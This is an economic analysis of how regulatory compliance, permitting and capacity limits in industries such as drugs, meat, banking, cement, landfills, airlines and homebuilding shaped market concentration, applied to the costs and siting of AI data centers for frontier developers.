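The number of companies fell from 51 to 23 partly because the industry introduced a third as many drugs, which leaves fewer companies with a new drug in any five-year period even if the rule affects them all equally. The innovation share of the four companies with the highest sales is better evidence. It matched their share of sales until 1966 and then nearly doubled. A few very successful drugs could have caused much of that increase, since the measure depends on sales. If the 1962 law caused the increase, its effect on concentration took more than five years to appear.

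Some economists instead attributed the fall in new drugs to companies having already made the easiest discoveries. That would have affected every country, so Grabowski and Vernon compared the United States with the United Kingdom, where controls were much lighter. Research spending per new drug rose in both countries, but more in the United States. They estimated that regulation alone had roughly doubled the American cost.

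Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, also used British trends as the control and grouped American companies by research spending. Research productivity collapsed at the smaller companies but fell only moderately at the largest, which apparently gained overall because weaker competition increased their sales. This is the outcome in Salop and Scheffman's model of raising rivals' costs.

The British comparison is imperfect because many drug companies worked in both countries. American companies also responded to the rules by testing drugs abroad first. By 1974 the large ones did this for about half of their new compounds, compared with almost none before 1966. A small company without foreign operations could license its drug to a foreign partner, but Grabowski and Vernon note that finding a partner and agreeing on terms was costly.

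Small companies later regained an important role in drug discovery. Biotechnology startups now discover many new drugs, and often license them or sell themselves to a large company that can pay for the later trials. So a costly approval process can leave room for small inventors while concentrating the final, most expensive stage in large companies.

Evidence from medical devices supports the link between approval rules and market entry. The FDA eased its rules for some types of device and left others unchanged. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2023) compared the two groups and found that the easier rules brought in more firms and more new technology, and that innovation increased most among small and inexperienced firms. This comparison is closer than one between countries because all the devices were under the same regulator and in the same economy.

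### Safety rules in meat plants

In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) issued new safety rules for meat and poultry plants. Each plant had to identify where contamination could occur in its process, set limits at those points, keep records and test for bacteria. Basic sanitation procedures and some testing began at all plants in January 1997. Plants with at least 500 employees needed a full hazard plan by January 1998. Those with 10 to 499 employees had until January 1999, and the smallest had until January 2000.

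The USDA-funded study *Exit of Meat Slaughter Plants During Implementation of the PR/HACCP Regulations* (Muth, Karns and colleagues, 2002) compared slaughter plants before and during the regulations' implementation.

| Plant size | Exit rate, 1993–96 | Exit rate, 1996–2000 | Entry rate, 1993–96 | Entry rate, 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 employees, or under $2.5 million in sales | 12.5% | 19.9% | 7.8% | 13.0% |
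| 10 to 500 employees | 16.4% | 17.0% | 6.6% | 6.4% |
| More than 500 employees | 3.4% | 1.6% | 11.9% | 0.0% |

Many more of the smallest plants closed, but many more also opened. Muth and colleagues attribute the openings to a strong economy, but if the rule had been a serious barrier to very small plants, their entry rate should still have fallen. The number of these plants fell 7%, from 609 in 1996 to 567 in early 2000, compared with a 5% fall in the earlier period.

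The two periods may also differ in length. If the first lasted three years and the second four, the same yearly risk of closing would have raised the smallest plants' exit rate from 12.5% to about 16% without any new rule. Most of the closures came before the smallest plants needed a hazard plan, although some owners may have closed because they saw the deadline coming.

Smaller plants were much more likely to close, even when Muth and colleagues controlled for plant age, local wages and market conditions. In a follow-up, *Did the Pathogen Reduction and Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points Regulation*, Muth, Wohlgenant and Karns (2007) found that small slaughter plants were more likely to close during the introduction of the rules than before it, but less likely afterwards. The rules may have hastened the closure of weak plants that would have closed within a few years anyway. Among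 plants that only processed meat, size did not affect whether they closed, according to Muth, Wohlgenant and colleagues (2003) in *Explaining Plant Exit in the U.S. Meat and Poultry Industries*.

Compliance costs were not a much heavier burden on small plants than on large ones. In the USDA report *Managing for Safer Food*, Ollinger (2003) found that earlier sanitation and process controls had taken about the same share of costs in both. Interviews by Muth and colleagues suggest why the same might be true of the 1996 rule. Large plants installed equipment such as steam pasteurization systems and hired as many as 20 quality-control staff. The smallest plants typically added about an hour of work a day for an existing employee, often the owner.

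Ollinger estimated that the rule raised a plant's total costs by about 1.1%. Most of those costs are for animals or meat, whose price the plant can't control, and the increase came to between 2.2% and 5.5% of its other costs. Similarly, utility collateral for a data center may be under 2% of the cost of a site including chips, but it is a larger share of the cost for a landlord that supplies only the building and the power connection.

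### New banks after the Dodd-Frank Act

Investors opened about 100 new banks a year in the United States before the 2008 financial crisis and about one a year afterwards. Many bankers blamed the drop on the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which tightened financial regulation.

Compliance became a large expense. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) notes that JPMorgan Chase, the country's largest bank, told shareholders it would add 13,000 employees between 2012 and 2014 to support regulatory, compliance and control work. That was about 5% of its workforce. A bank with 20 employees could match that proportion by hiring one compliance officer, but one person might not have all the kinds of expertise it needs.

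Low interest rates are a rival explanation. A small bank earns most of its income from the gap between what it charges on loans and what it pays on deposits. When the Federal Reserve kept short-term rates near zero, loan rates fell, but banks could not cut deposit rates much below zero, so the gap narrowed. The weak economy also reduced demand for loans. Together, these conditions would have made starting a bank unattractive even under the old rules.

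Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated how bank entry responded to economic conditions from 1976 to 2013. They concluded at least 75% of the decline would have happened without any change in regulation. Dodd-Frank could still have had an effect, but a much smaller one than the fall from 100 to one suggests. Their estimate depends heavily on the model, because every American bank faced the new rules and low interest rates at the same time, and rates had not been so low in the earlier decades of their data.

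### Compliance costs by firm size

Trebbi and colleagues measured compliance costs across the US economy. They identified the tasks related to regulation in a database of 19,636 tasks that workers perform in different occupations. They combined these with wage data from about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014 to estimate the share of each firm's wages that pays for compliance. The average was 1.3% under a narrow definition and 3.3% under a broad one that included taxes.

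Compliance spending as a share of wages rises with firm size up to about 500 employees, then falls. At the peak, the share is about 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest. The largest firms therefore have an advantage over mid-sized ones, but their share is still about 25% higher than that of the smallest firms. Trebbi and colleagues considered three causes of this pattern.

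Fixed costs would explain why the share falls among larger firms. A company needs someone who understands air permits whether it runs one plant or ten, and a large company can keep that person busy full-time. The share of compliance work done by specialists is almost three times as high at firms with 5,000 employees as at firms with 50, which supports this explanation.

Lighter rules for small firms would explain why the share rises at first. Many US regulations exempt firms below a certain size or require less of them, a practice economists call regulatory tiering. As a firm grows, it loses these exemptions before it is large enough to benefit much from specialists.

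Uneven enforcement could produce the same rise. If inspectors rarely visited small firms, those firms would have less reason to spend on compliance, even if the rules applied to everyone. To separate this from regulatory tiering, Trebbi and colleagues relied on differences in how much each federal agency affects a firm, which depend on the firm's industry, technology and location. They compared how a firm's compliance spending changed when its most relevant agencies added requirements with how it changed when those agencies increased inspections. They found evidence for lighter rules but none that enforcement contributed to the pattern.

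The measure covers only existing firms, so it omits companies that regulation prevented from starting, a serious gap for questions about entry. It also does not separate out the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system, which matters most to new firms.

The measure also omits the cost of delay. If a data center developer waited a year for an air permit, the measure would include the wages of the people handling the application but not the income lost that year.

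Firms operating in several states spend a larger share on compliance than firms of the same size in a single state. This would somewhat offset the advantage a data center company gets from spreading its sites across states.

### How far this applies to frontier developers

Most of these studies compare small companies with large ones, but every frontier developer is large. The top size group in Trebbi and colleagues' data begins at 4,000 employees, so the results cannot show whether a company with 5,000 employees is at a disadvantage to Amazon. Compliance staff also cost very little compared with chips. Employing 200 permitting specialists at $250,000 each would cost a developer $50 million a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026.

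The results apply more directly to the companies that build and lease data centers, some of which are small, and to startups that want to train their first large model. The GDPR study suggests one way these firms could lose business even if they could afford to comply. When permits become riskier, an AI developer may prefer a landlord with a long record of winning approvals, just as websites kept Google. A lender might also favor such landlords when choosing which projects to finance.

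The meat rules and GDPR mainly required companies to adjust once, and much of the measured effect faded within months or a few years. Data center permits are more like drug approvals, because a company needs a new one for each site, spends money before it knows whether it will get the permit, and earns nothing from the site while it waits. Frontier developers keep needing new sites, so their landlords will face this process repeatedly. This makes the drug industry's experience the more worrying precedent. That experience also suggests that the number of developers could hold steady for several years before an effect appeared.

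### Exemptions by company size and by megawatt

A government can offset large companies' advantage by exempting small ones, and Trebbi and colleagues' results suggest that such exemptions give the smallest firms the lowest compliance costs. But a firm that would lose its exemption by growing has a reason to stay small, and Trebbi and colleagues cite evidence from Europe that too many firms remain below an efficient size.

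Data center rules such as New York's moratorium and AEP Ohio's tariff set their thresholds by megawatts at a site, so they exempt small data centers rather than small companies. A hyperscaler can build a 20-megawatt site without meeting AEP Ohio's terms, while a startup that needs 500 megawatts in one place must meet them. AEP Ohio's collateral waiver even favors the strongest companies.

Size thresholds based on power are reasonable for protecting the grid. A 500-megawatt data center needs the same lines and substations whether a startup or Google owns it. Exempting the startup from collateral would move the risk of its failure to the utility's other customers. Similar reasoning applied to the meat rules, because bacteria from a small plant are as dangerous as those from a large one. The USDA gave small plants more time to comply but did not exempt them.

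A regulator that wanted to help smaller companies could base relief on each company's total contracted power. Suppose a utility required no collateral for a company's first 200 megawatts. A company with only the 500-megawatt site from the earlier illustration would then post about $202 million instead of $336 million, a saving of 40%. A company with 10,000 megawatts would save 2%. If the utility instead exempted only companies with less than 200 megawatts in total, a company that grew from 199 to 201 megawatts would go from posting nothing to posting about $135 million.

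Either version would require the utility to decide whose megawatts to count. Developers set up a separate company for each site, which would look small unless the utility traced its owners. Leasing makes this harder. At Lake Mariner, an exemption based on the size of the site's developer, TeraWulf, could reduce costs for Anthropic. Some state AI laws avoid this by basing the threshold on the AI developer's revenue, but a utility's contract is usually with the data center's owner, whose revenue is a poor guide to the size of the AI company using it.

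## What permits and capacity limits did to cement, landfills, airlines and homebuilding

The owner of a data center needs permission to build on a particular piece of land, as does the owner of a cement plant, landfill or housing development. Airlines face a similar limit because they need scarce takeoff and landing times at crowded airports. These industries are more like data centers than websites or banks are, but the rules did not push them all in the same direction.

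### New cement plants after 1990

Cement is the powder that binds concrete, and it is expensive to move. Shipping a ton 200 to 300 miles cost about $19 when a ton sold for about $67 on average, so most plants sell to nearby customers. In 2000 about 40 companies ran the country's 116 plants, but the typical regional market had only four competitors.

The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act required every cement plant to have an operating permit, which the industry expected to cost $5 million to $10 million. A company opening a new plant also had to pay engineers to study its effects on local air and water, and the plant had to pass certification tests. Industry sources put the cost of these studies and tests at another $5 million to $10 million. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took 12 years to issue final limits on the newly regulated pollutants, so the cost of making cement hardly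 changed in the meantime. The amendments therefore mostly raised the cost of entry at first.

That cost includes things that never appear on an invoice, such as delay and the risk of refusal. Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, inferred the cost from companies' behavior between 1980 and 1998. Ryan first estimated how often companies opened, closed or expanded plants, given their own capacity and that of their local rivals. Ryan then simulated how much a new plant would earn over its life, and looked for the entry costs that would make the observed behavior profitable.

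Suppose a new plant would be worth $50 million after the company had paid for the kiln and other equipment. If companies enter such markets about 10% of the time, then about 10% of potential entrants must face other entry costs below $50 million. Ryan estimates that 9.6% did before the amendments and 3.8% did after. The average entry cost rose by only 22%, from $183 million to $223 million. Most potential plants would have been unprofitable anyway, but the rise mattered because it eliminated many of the unusually cheap projects that companies might have built. In the data, companies opened 15 plants before 1990 and four afterwards.

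Ryan then simulated a market of average size over 200 years, with two existing plants and room for two more.

| | Entry costs from before 1990 | Entry costs from after 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Years with four firms | 132 | 78 |
| Years with three firms | 61 | 98 |
| Years with two firms | 9 | 23 |
| Average price per ton | $66.82 | $68.36 |
| Value of the largest firm's profits | $549 million | $580 million |

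The average number of firms falls from 3.6 to 3.3. The largest firm gains about $30 million, several times what its operating permit costs. Customers lose about $63 million because they pay more and buy less. The higher entry cost benefits only firms that are already in the market. In a second simulation, which starts with no plants, firms lose money overall because all of them have to pay that cost.

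The EPA's engineering estimate put the cost of certification at no more than $5 million per plant. Such an estimate adds up what existing plants spend, so it leaves out the plants nobody builds and the higher price customers then pay for every ton. It also implies that existing companies lost money, although the larger ones probably gained. Ryan put the national loss at $810 million or more, at least $300 million above what the engineering figure implied. These totals exclude the benefits of cleaner air.

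The estimate has a standard error of $486 million, so the data do not rule out a loss close to zero. The law also applied to the whole country at once, so Ryan had no comparison group. Anything else that discouraged entry after 1990 would look like a higher entry cost. Cement's price, adjusted for inflation, had fallen 38% during the 1980s, which could have discouraged some companies. The inferred increase in entry cost, about $41 million, is also at least four times what the industry expected the new tests to cost. Delay and legal risk might explain the gap, but so might changes unrelated to the law.

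### Landfills after 1991

In the mid-1980s governments owned nearly 85% of American landfills, and more than 80% of those took in less than 17.5 tons of waste a day. In October 1991 the EPA issued rules, known as Subtitle D, under a 1984 law. They governed a landfill's location, design, operation, groundwater monitoring and closure, and required owners to show they could pay for closing it, according to the Mercatus Center's *The Cost of Municipal Solid Waste Regulation*.

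The number of landfills fell from about 8,000 in 1988 to 3,558 in 1994, according to a trade magazine survey cited in the EPA's *Recent Consolidation and Acquisitions Within the Solid Waste Industry* (1997). Over roughly the same period, remaining capacity in 21 states grew by 68%, because companies expanded old sites and opened a few very large ones. The big waste companies the EPA tracked owned 345 landfills in 1991 and 341 in 1994, so their share of the market grew while thousands of other landfills closed.

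Large landfills had a cost advantage that did not depend on the rules, because choosing, preparing and excavating a site costs far less per ton when the landfill is big. For new landfills that met the rules, total costs ranged from $36 a ton at the largest to $144 at the smallest, according to the EPA's *Market Effects of the Financial Test* (1997). These figures include the liners and monitoring that the rules required, so they don't show how large the gap would have been without them.

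Prices are a better guide to what the rules added. In 1992 large landfills charged about $31.50 a ton, compared with $29 for all landfills. Small sites could compete despite their high potential costs because many were old, had cheap land and did not charge enough to cover proper closure. The EPA reported that once the rules applied, many small landfills closed and the others had to raise their prices. Large landfills already had economies of scale, but a small town could avoid most of the disadvantage of being small by running a simple dump until Subtitle D took away that option.

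The timing suggests that the rules were not the only cause. *EPA's New Landfill Rules Protect Only the Largest Garbage Haulers* (1992), an article in the campaign newsletter Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, put the number of landfills at 6,500 soon after the EPA issued the rules. If that is right, about a third of the decline came before the final rules existed. However, the EPA had proposed them in 1988, and some owners may have closed landfills early to avoid the rules. The historical counts are also imprecise. Blair and Hite (2005) followed individual Ohio landfills over time and found that environmental regulation significantly affected both their location and the industry's concentration.

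Most of the closed landfills were town dumps that served local residents and did not compete in the usual sense. Meanwhile, the number of large private companies had been rising. In the mid-1980s, the EPA found as few as three with enough net worth to qualify for a proposed financial test. It had 13 in its sample by 1991, but mergers removed two of them by 1994.

Landfill owners normally had to buy a guarantee that money would be available for closure, which cost about 1.5% of the guaranteed sum each year. This came to $4.30 a ton at a landfill taking 25 tons a day and $0.94 a ton at one taking 750. The EPA proposed to exempt companies that passed a test of financial strength, and supporters of smaller companies objected that this would create a barrier to entry. The test closely resembles AEP Ohio's collateral waiver for customers with strong credit.

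The EPA replied that the effect would be small. Guarantees made up less than 3% of a typical landfill's total costs, and a customer who switched to a distant landfill to save a dollar a ton would spend several dollars more on hauling. Collateral is also a small part of a data center's full cost. But sending data long distances costs little, so a small data center landlord can't rely on distance to protect it from a larger competitor in another state.

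### Airport slots and who keeps them

In 1968 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limited the number of flights at five congested airports. An airline there needed a slot, the right to take off or land at a particular time. Three US airports still have strict slot controls: Reagan National in Washington, and Kennedy and LaGuardia in New York.

Airlines keep their slots mainly by continuing to use them, generally at least 80% of the time over two months. *Slot-Controlled Airports*, a 2012 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, recommended that the FAA apply this requirement to each slot individually. Airlines have been able to buy, sell and lease slots since 1985, but the Department of Justice has pointed out that large airlines have little reason to sell or lease to low-cost ones, since cheaper flights would reduce their own revenue. A newcomer may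 therefore be unable to buy slots even if it has enough money.

Airlines can also hold on to scarce gates. In GAO's *Airline Competition* (2026), seven airlines, trade associations and consumer advocates described how some airlines "squat" on gates by using smaller planes or running fewer flights, just enough to meet their agreement with the airport. Some airports let their dominant airline veto or delay an expansion that would raise airlines' fees. When a weaker airline fails, its gates may go to a stronger one. Spirit Airlines sold two gates at Chicago's O'Hare airport to American Airlines in December 2025 for $15 million each, and stopped flying in May 2026.

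The government has redistributed slots a few times. In 1996 GAO recommended taking some slots back from the largest holders and distributing them by lottery. The Department of Transportation made it easier for newcomers to get exemptions, and later granted 93. A larger transfer followed the 2013 merger of American Airlines and US Airways, which together would have held 69% of the slots at Reagan National. As a condition of the merger, the Department of Justice (2014) required them to give up slots to low-cost airlines.

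American sold 104 slots at Reagan National and 34 at LaGuardia to Southwest, JetBlue and Virgin America for more than $425 million, or over $3 million each, according to *Slot Divestitures and Price Competition at Reagan National and LaGuardia* (Le and Yimga, 2023). At Reagan National, the low-cost airlines' share rose from 6.4% to 18.2%, and American, the merged airline, kept 57.2%. The buyers were new or small at these airports, but they were established airlines, and Southwest is one of the four largest in the country.

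Le and Yimga compared fares in early 2012 and early 2016 with fares on routes that neither the merger nor the slot sales affected. On Reagan National routes where American and US Airways had not competed with each other, round-trip fares fell 8% and one-way fares fell 19%. The regression implies that fares stayed about level on routes where the two had competed. Le and Yimga report increases of 5% and 21% on those routes, but these are relative to the airport's other routes, so they roughly cancel out the declines there. At LaGuardia most fares held steady or fell.

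The sales therefore seem to have helped passengers, but the buyers could choose where to use their slots and did not necessarily fly the routes that had lost a competitor. In the theoretical model of *Competitive effects of exchanges or sales of airport landing slots* (2017), moving slots from large to small holders also usually benefits customers, although some less popular routes may lose service. Park (2020) found that such transfers can help some groups of passengers at others' expense.

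Slot controls at three airports have not stopped competition from increasing elsewhere. On the country's busiest routes, the average number of airlines carrying at least 5% of passengers rose from 3.99 in 2007 to 4.64 in 2024, according to GAO. Ultra-low-cost airlines expanded nationally through the many airports without slot controls, though they had trouble getting gates at some of them.

### Small builders and strict land-use rules

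American homebuilders were once more productive and built larger projects. D'Amico and colleagues found that the number of homes started per construction worker was flat from 1900 until the mid-1930s, rose steeply until about 1970, and then fell sharply. The largest builders of the 1960s put thousands of homes on single sites of more than 5,000 acres. The share of homes in large projects has since fallen by over a third. In a sample of 3,600 parcels that developers bought between 2013 and 2018, the median size was seven acres.

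Today's homebuilding firms are small too. Two-fifths of the people who build new single-family houses work in firms with fewer than five employees, compared with 2% of manufacturing workers. Housing construction firms with at least 500 employees produce four times as many homes per worker as those with fewer than 20.

Local governments began adopting many more land-use controls around 1970, when productivity started to decline. A builder often needs years of meetings and negotiations to get a project approved, and small projects are easier for neighbors to accept. D'Amico and colleagues attribute part of the decline to these controls. In their model, the controls keep projects small, which keeps firms small.

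To test this, they compared places using an index of how strict local land-use rules are. The table shows the difference associated with one standard deviation of extra strictness, roughly the gap between Atlanta and San Francisco.

| Measure | Difference in the stricter area |
|---|---|
| Revenue per establishment, construction of buildings | 12% lower |
| Share of workers in large firms, construction of buildings | One-third lower |
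| Revenue per worker, all construction | Over 5% lower |
| Capital per worker, all construction | 5% lower |

An establishment is a single place of business, so small establishments could be local offices of large companies. The lower share of workers in large firms suggests that this is not the main explanation.

These are correlations, and strict areas differ from lenient ones in other ways. San Francisco has little empty land left, so projects there would probably be small under any rules. The national timing is suggestive, but much else changed in the American economy around 1970. D'Amico and colleagues calculate that residential construction would be about 60% more productive if its firms had the same size distribution as manufacturing firms, but this assumes that half of the link between size and productivity is causal.

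Even with these doubts, homebuilding is good evidence against the idea that difficult permits always lead to a few giant companies. Land-use approval is one of the slowest and least predictable permit systems in the United States, yet homebuilding has a very large number of tiny firms. These firms survive partly because building a house takes little capital. A carpenter with a few employees can build one, but could not raise the capital for a gigawatt data center even if permits were easy to get.

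### How data centers compare

Four features help explain why these industries developed differently.

| | Cement | Landfills | Airport slots | Homebuilding | Data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are large projects harder to get approved? | No | No, the rules favored them | No | Yes | Partly, through size thresholds |
| Do the rules spare existing sites? | Mostly | No | Yes | Yes, but each new project needs approval | Mostly |
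| Can a newcomer use someone else's capacity? | By buying a plant | Yes, for a fee per ton | Yes, if a holder agrees | By buying approved land | Yes, by renting it |
| How far does the market extend? | One region | One region | One route | One local area | The whole country or further |

Of the four industries, only homebuilding had rules that made large projects harder to approve, and it is the one where firms became smaller. Local opposition to data centers also tends to focus on large ones, but data centers have so far grown larger despite the rules, whereas housing projects shrank. Most formal rules for data centers use a threshold, such as New York's 50 megawatts, and a frontier developer has little use for a site that small. Above the threshold, a company faces the same rule at 100 megawatts as at 1,000, so it might as well ask for the larger site. The 40 campuses that SemiAnalysis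 counted in an advanced stage of construction average about 600 megawatts each.

How the rules treated existing sites mattered most in cement. Existing plants did not have to pass the extra tests required of new ones, and Ryan's simulations suggest that this made the larger companies better off. Landfill owners got no such protection, and the weakest existing sites closed. Data center rules are closer to the cement case, since moratoriums and new tariffs mostly exempt existing sites. But Ryan assumed that demand for cement would not grow. A cement company could keep serving the same customers from the same kiln for decades, whereas a frontier developer soon outgrows its existing sites. The exemption is therefore worth less to the developer unless growth slows.

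Growth also affects newcomers, but it is hard to predict whether it helps or hurts them. Ryan expected rising demand to encourage companies to compete harder to enter, but noted that those that entered might build on such a large scale that they left less room for others. The second possibility fits AI fairly well because the leading developers are trying to secure so much capacity.

Airlines that hold scarce airport slots compete with the airlines that want to use them, so American Airlines loses customers if it leases a slot to JetBlue. A data center landlord such as TeraWulf does not train frontier models, so it has no similar reason to refuse a new developer. Google does train them, but it supplies Anthropic anyway, and SpaceX also rents chips to Anthropic. A rival can therefore obtain data center capacity much more easily than a slot at Reagan National. That could change if power became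 so scarce that a company had to choose between running its own models and a competitor's.

Holding unused capacity is more expensive for a data center company than for an airline. An airline can keep an airport slot by flying a small plane, which still earns fares. A data center under a tariff like AEP Ohio's owes a minimum bill even if it uses no power. A rich company might still pay this to stay ahead of a rival, but doing so at several sites would be costly. Hoarding is easier early in a utility's queue, where a company can hold a place for the price of a study until it has to sign a contract.

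The largest difference between these industries and frontier AI is probably the geographic size of the market. If no one opens a new cement plant in Alabama, builders there pay more, because cement from far away is too expensive. But a developer that can't open a data center in New York can train its model in Ohio and serve New Yorkers from there. A local rule can therefore affect competition among frontier developers only if many other places adopt similar rules or the remaining sites are already full.

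Who pays for a local rule depends on how much of the industry it covers. *Pass-Through in a Concentrated Industry* (Miller, Osborne and Sheu, 2014) used nearly 40 years of cement data and found that companies passed a cost increase on to customers in full when it affected the whole industry. When it affected only one company, that company absorbed part of it, and absorbed more if it faced more competition. A landlord in a state with unusually expensive rules is like that single company. Its tenants can go elsewhere, so it would have to accept a lower profit or lose them. If most states adopted similar charges, landlords could pass them on.

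The number of local facilities is a poor guide to the number of companies. There were about 40 cement producers nationally but only four in a typical region. More than half of all landfills closed within six years of 1988, but there were more large waste companies in the early 1990s than in the mid-1980s. Eight large airlines merged into four between 2008 and 2013, but the average passenger on a busy route had more airlines to choose from in 2024 than in 2007.

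An AI developer can share a campus with other developers or use dozens of campuses. If permits became so hard to get that only 20 very large campuses opened in 2028 instead of 60 smaller ones, the number of frontier developers would not necessarily change. It would depend on who owned the 20 campuses and whether the owners rented to anyone else.

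## How much siting and power costs add to the costs of chips and capital

Frontier development would be concentrated even if land, permits and grid connections were free and immediate, because few organizations can pay for a gigawatt of chips. Difficulty getting land, permits and power adds to that cost by raising a campus's bills and delaying its opening. The increase in bills is small compared with the price of the chips, but delay is far more expensive. Once the chips have arrived, a month's wait can cost more than a doubling of electricity prices would add in a year.

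### The cost of a one-gigawatt campus

Estimates of the up-front cost depend mostly on the chips. For Nvidia's GB200, the research firm Bernstein calculated about $35 billion per gigawatt, close to Epoch AI's $38 billion. Nvidia's figure was $50–60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), but Bernstein thought Nvidia probably had future chips in mind. Estimates also differ for OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt campus in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives $32 billion, while Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) forecasts "well over $40 billion".

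The manufacturer Foxconn estimates that a data center using Vera Rubin, the generation of chips after GB200 and GB300, costs up to $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. A one-gigawatt campus holds up to 3,557 racks, which are cabinets full of chips, and each rack costs about $9.1 million. The racks come to $32.4 billion, which leaves $14.6 billion for buildings, cooling, power equipment and everything else.

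Comparing these sums with a yearly electricity bill requires spreading them over the years the equipment lasts. Epoch AI calculates a yearly cost, covering wear and financing, by multiplying the price of servers and networking by 0.24 and the price of buildings by 0.13. Chips have the higher factor because they go out of date sooner. The table applies these factors to Foxconn's figures and adds the main power costs, but leaves out staff, maintenance and taxes.

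| Item, for one gigawatt | Up front | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Racks of chips | $32.4 billion | $7.8 billion |
| Buildings, power equipment and the rest | $14.6 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Electricity at $60 per MWh, full load | – | $0.53 billion |
| Extra if the electricity price doubles | – | $0.53 billion |
| Extra for grid upgrades, at SpaceX's figure for Arizona | $0.6 billion | $0.08 billion |
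| Extra for an on-site power plant, before fuel | $5 billion | $0.65 billion |

A one-gigawatt campus running at full load uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year, which cost $526 million at $60 each. Including the racks and buildings, the campus costs about $10.2 billion a year. Doubling the electricity price would add another $526 million a year, which is 5% of that annual cost and about 1% of the up-front cost.

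Electricity's share of the yearly cost doesn't change much under other assumptions. Epoch AI's model uses a higher price, 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, but has the equipment running at an average of 71% of capacity. Electricity then costs about $590 million a year, or 7% of the model's $8.5 billion annual total. Foxconn expects a power bill of $1.3 billion, which implies a price of about 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even at that price, electricity would be only about 12% of the yearly cost.

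Uncertainty about chip costs matters more than uncertainty about power costs. Bernstein estimates that a Vera Rubin rack costs $9.1 million, while Morgan Stanley estimates $7.8 million. Over 3,557 racks, the difference is $4.6 billion, enough to buy nearly nine years of electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour. The useful life of the chips is also uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate of the total annual cost rises from $8.5 billion to $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years, and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

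The grid upgrade figure comes from SpaceX's proposed campus in Cochise County, Arizona, which could draw up to 6 gigawatts. SpaceX cites $3.6 billion of upgrades, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026). That is $600 million per gigawatt if SpaceX builds the whole campus. Collateral on the scale of the earlier 500-megawatt example would add about $10 million a year in bank fees.

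The $5 billion figure for an on-site plant comes from Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, and is about twice the cost implied by the earlier gas plant example. It is the only power cost in the table that could be large enough to exclude a company on its own. Developers used to be able to secure a grid connection for a large site with a few million dollars, but Holbrook and colleagues write that the capital needed for on-site power now "blocks many projects".

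### When the price is small but the supply can fail

Akimitsu's paper on the AI supply chain offers a general way to think about these numbers. If an input accounts for a share θ of a product's cost, then for small changes

percentage rise in the product's cost = θ × percentage rise in the input's price.

When electricity makes up 7% of a data center's annual cost, a 10% rise in its price raises that cost by 0.7%. The smaller an input's share of the total cost, the less a given price rise adds, even if only a few suppliers sell the input. But this calculation assumes that the buyer can still get the input. Without it, the buyer can't produce anything, even if the input was almost free. Akimitsu's main example is gallium, a metal that makes up a negligible part of a chip's cost and comes almost entirely from China. A higher gallium price would hardly affect chip buyers, but an export ban could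 stop production.

Akimitsu calls electricity a partial exception because it is the largest single cost of running a model once the hardware is in place. But electricity is a small share of the full cost including hardware, so the same reasoning applies. For the Arizona campus, for example, SpaceX can afford $3.6 billion of grid upgrades, but it also needs the county's approval, and the state's attorney general has asked the county to delay a vote planned for December 9.

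Grid power is easier to replace than gallium. A chipmaker without gallium may have no substitute at any price, but a developer without a grid connection can often build its own power plant at a higher cost, provided it can obtain the equipment, fuel and permits. Developers are therefore more likely to get power late than not at all, so the main cost to estimate is the cost of delay.

### What a year's delay costs

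One measure is what customers pay to use a gigawatt of AI computing for a year, which Modo Energy's *The $10-billion dollar case for on-site gas at data centers* (2026) calculates from disclosed contracts. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said $40 billion, but *Adding It Up* (Collins, 2026) found that customers pay that much only in deals of three to six months. In contracts of five years or longer, they pay between $10 billion and just under $20 billion a year. SemiAnalysis reports still higher prices for large blocks of computing that are available soon.

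| Measure | Value of one gigawatt for a year |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's five-year contract with IREN, a neocloud | $9.7 billion |
| Contracts of five years or longer | $10 billion to just under $20 billion |
| Four large second-quarter deals by Nebius | $20–25 billion |
| Deals of three to six months | about $40 billion |
| Large blocks available soon | up to $50 billion |
| Potential revenue from selling access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models | over $100 billion |

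The last figure is much too high as an average for a frontier developer, because it assumes that the whole gigawatt is used to serve paid requests. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue was approaching $45 billion in May 2026. OpenAI estimates that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and it has added more since. Its annualized revenue was therefore at most about $32 billion per gigawatt.

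A campus that opens a year late earns its revenue later, with older chips, so it does not permanently lose the full year's revenue. The loss depends on what the owner has already bought. If a town refuses a permit early on, the developer may lose only about $1 million, the amount Project Aquila had spent. If the building is ready but the racks have not arrived, interest on $14.6 billion costs about $1.2 billion a year at an assumed rate of 8%.

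The worst case is a finished campus full of chips with no power. Interest on $47 billion is $3.8 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so after a year a competitor could buy the same performance for about $24.9 billion instead of $32.4 billion, and the idle racks would have lost $7.5 billion in value. Together, the interest and lost value come to about $11.3 billion, which is close to a year's rent under the cheaper long-term contracts. Rent has to cover those same costs, so adding the lost rent would count the loss twice.

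The estimate for chip aging may currently be too high. Hourly chip rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026, so older chips may be holding their value. But when rental prices are rising, an idle campus also loses more income.

Doubling the electricity price for five years would cost $2.6 billion, less than the cost of three months of this kind of delay. At IREN's contract rate, a $5 billion on-site plant would pay for itself if it brought the opening forward by about six months, which is much less than the wait for a grid connection in many places. Holbrook and colleagues calculate 20 days, using $100 billion of revenue per gigawatt.

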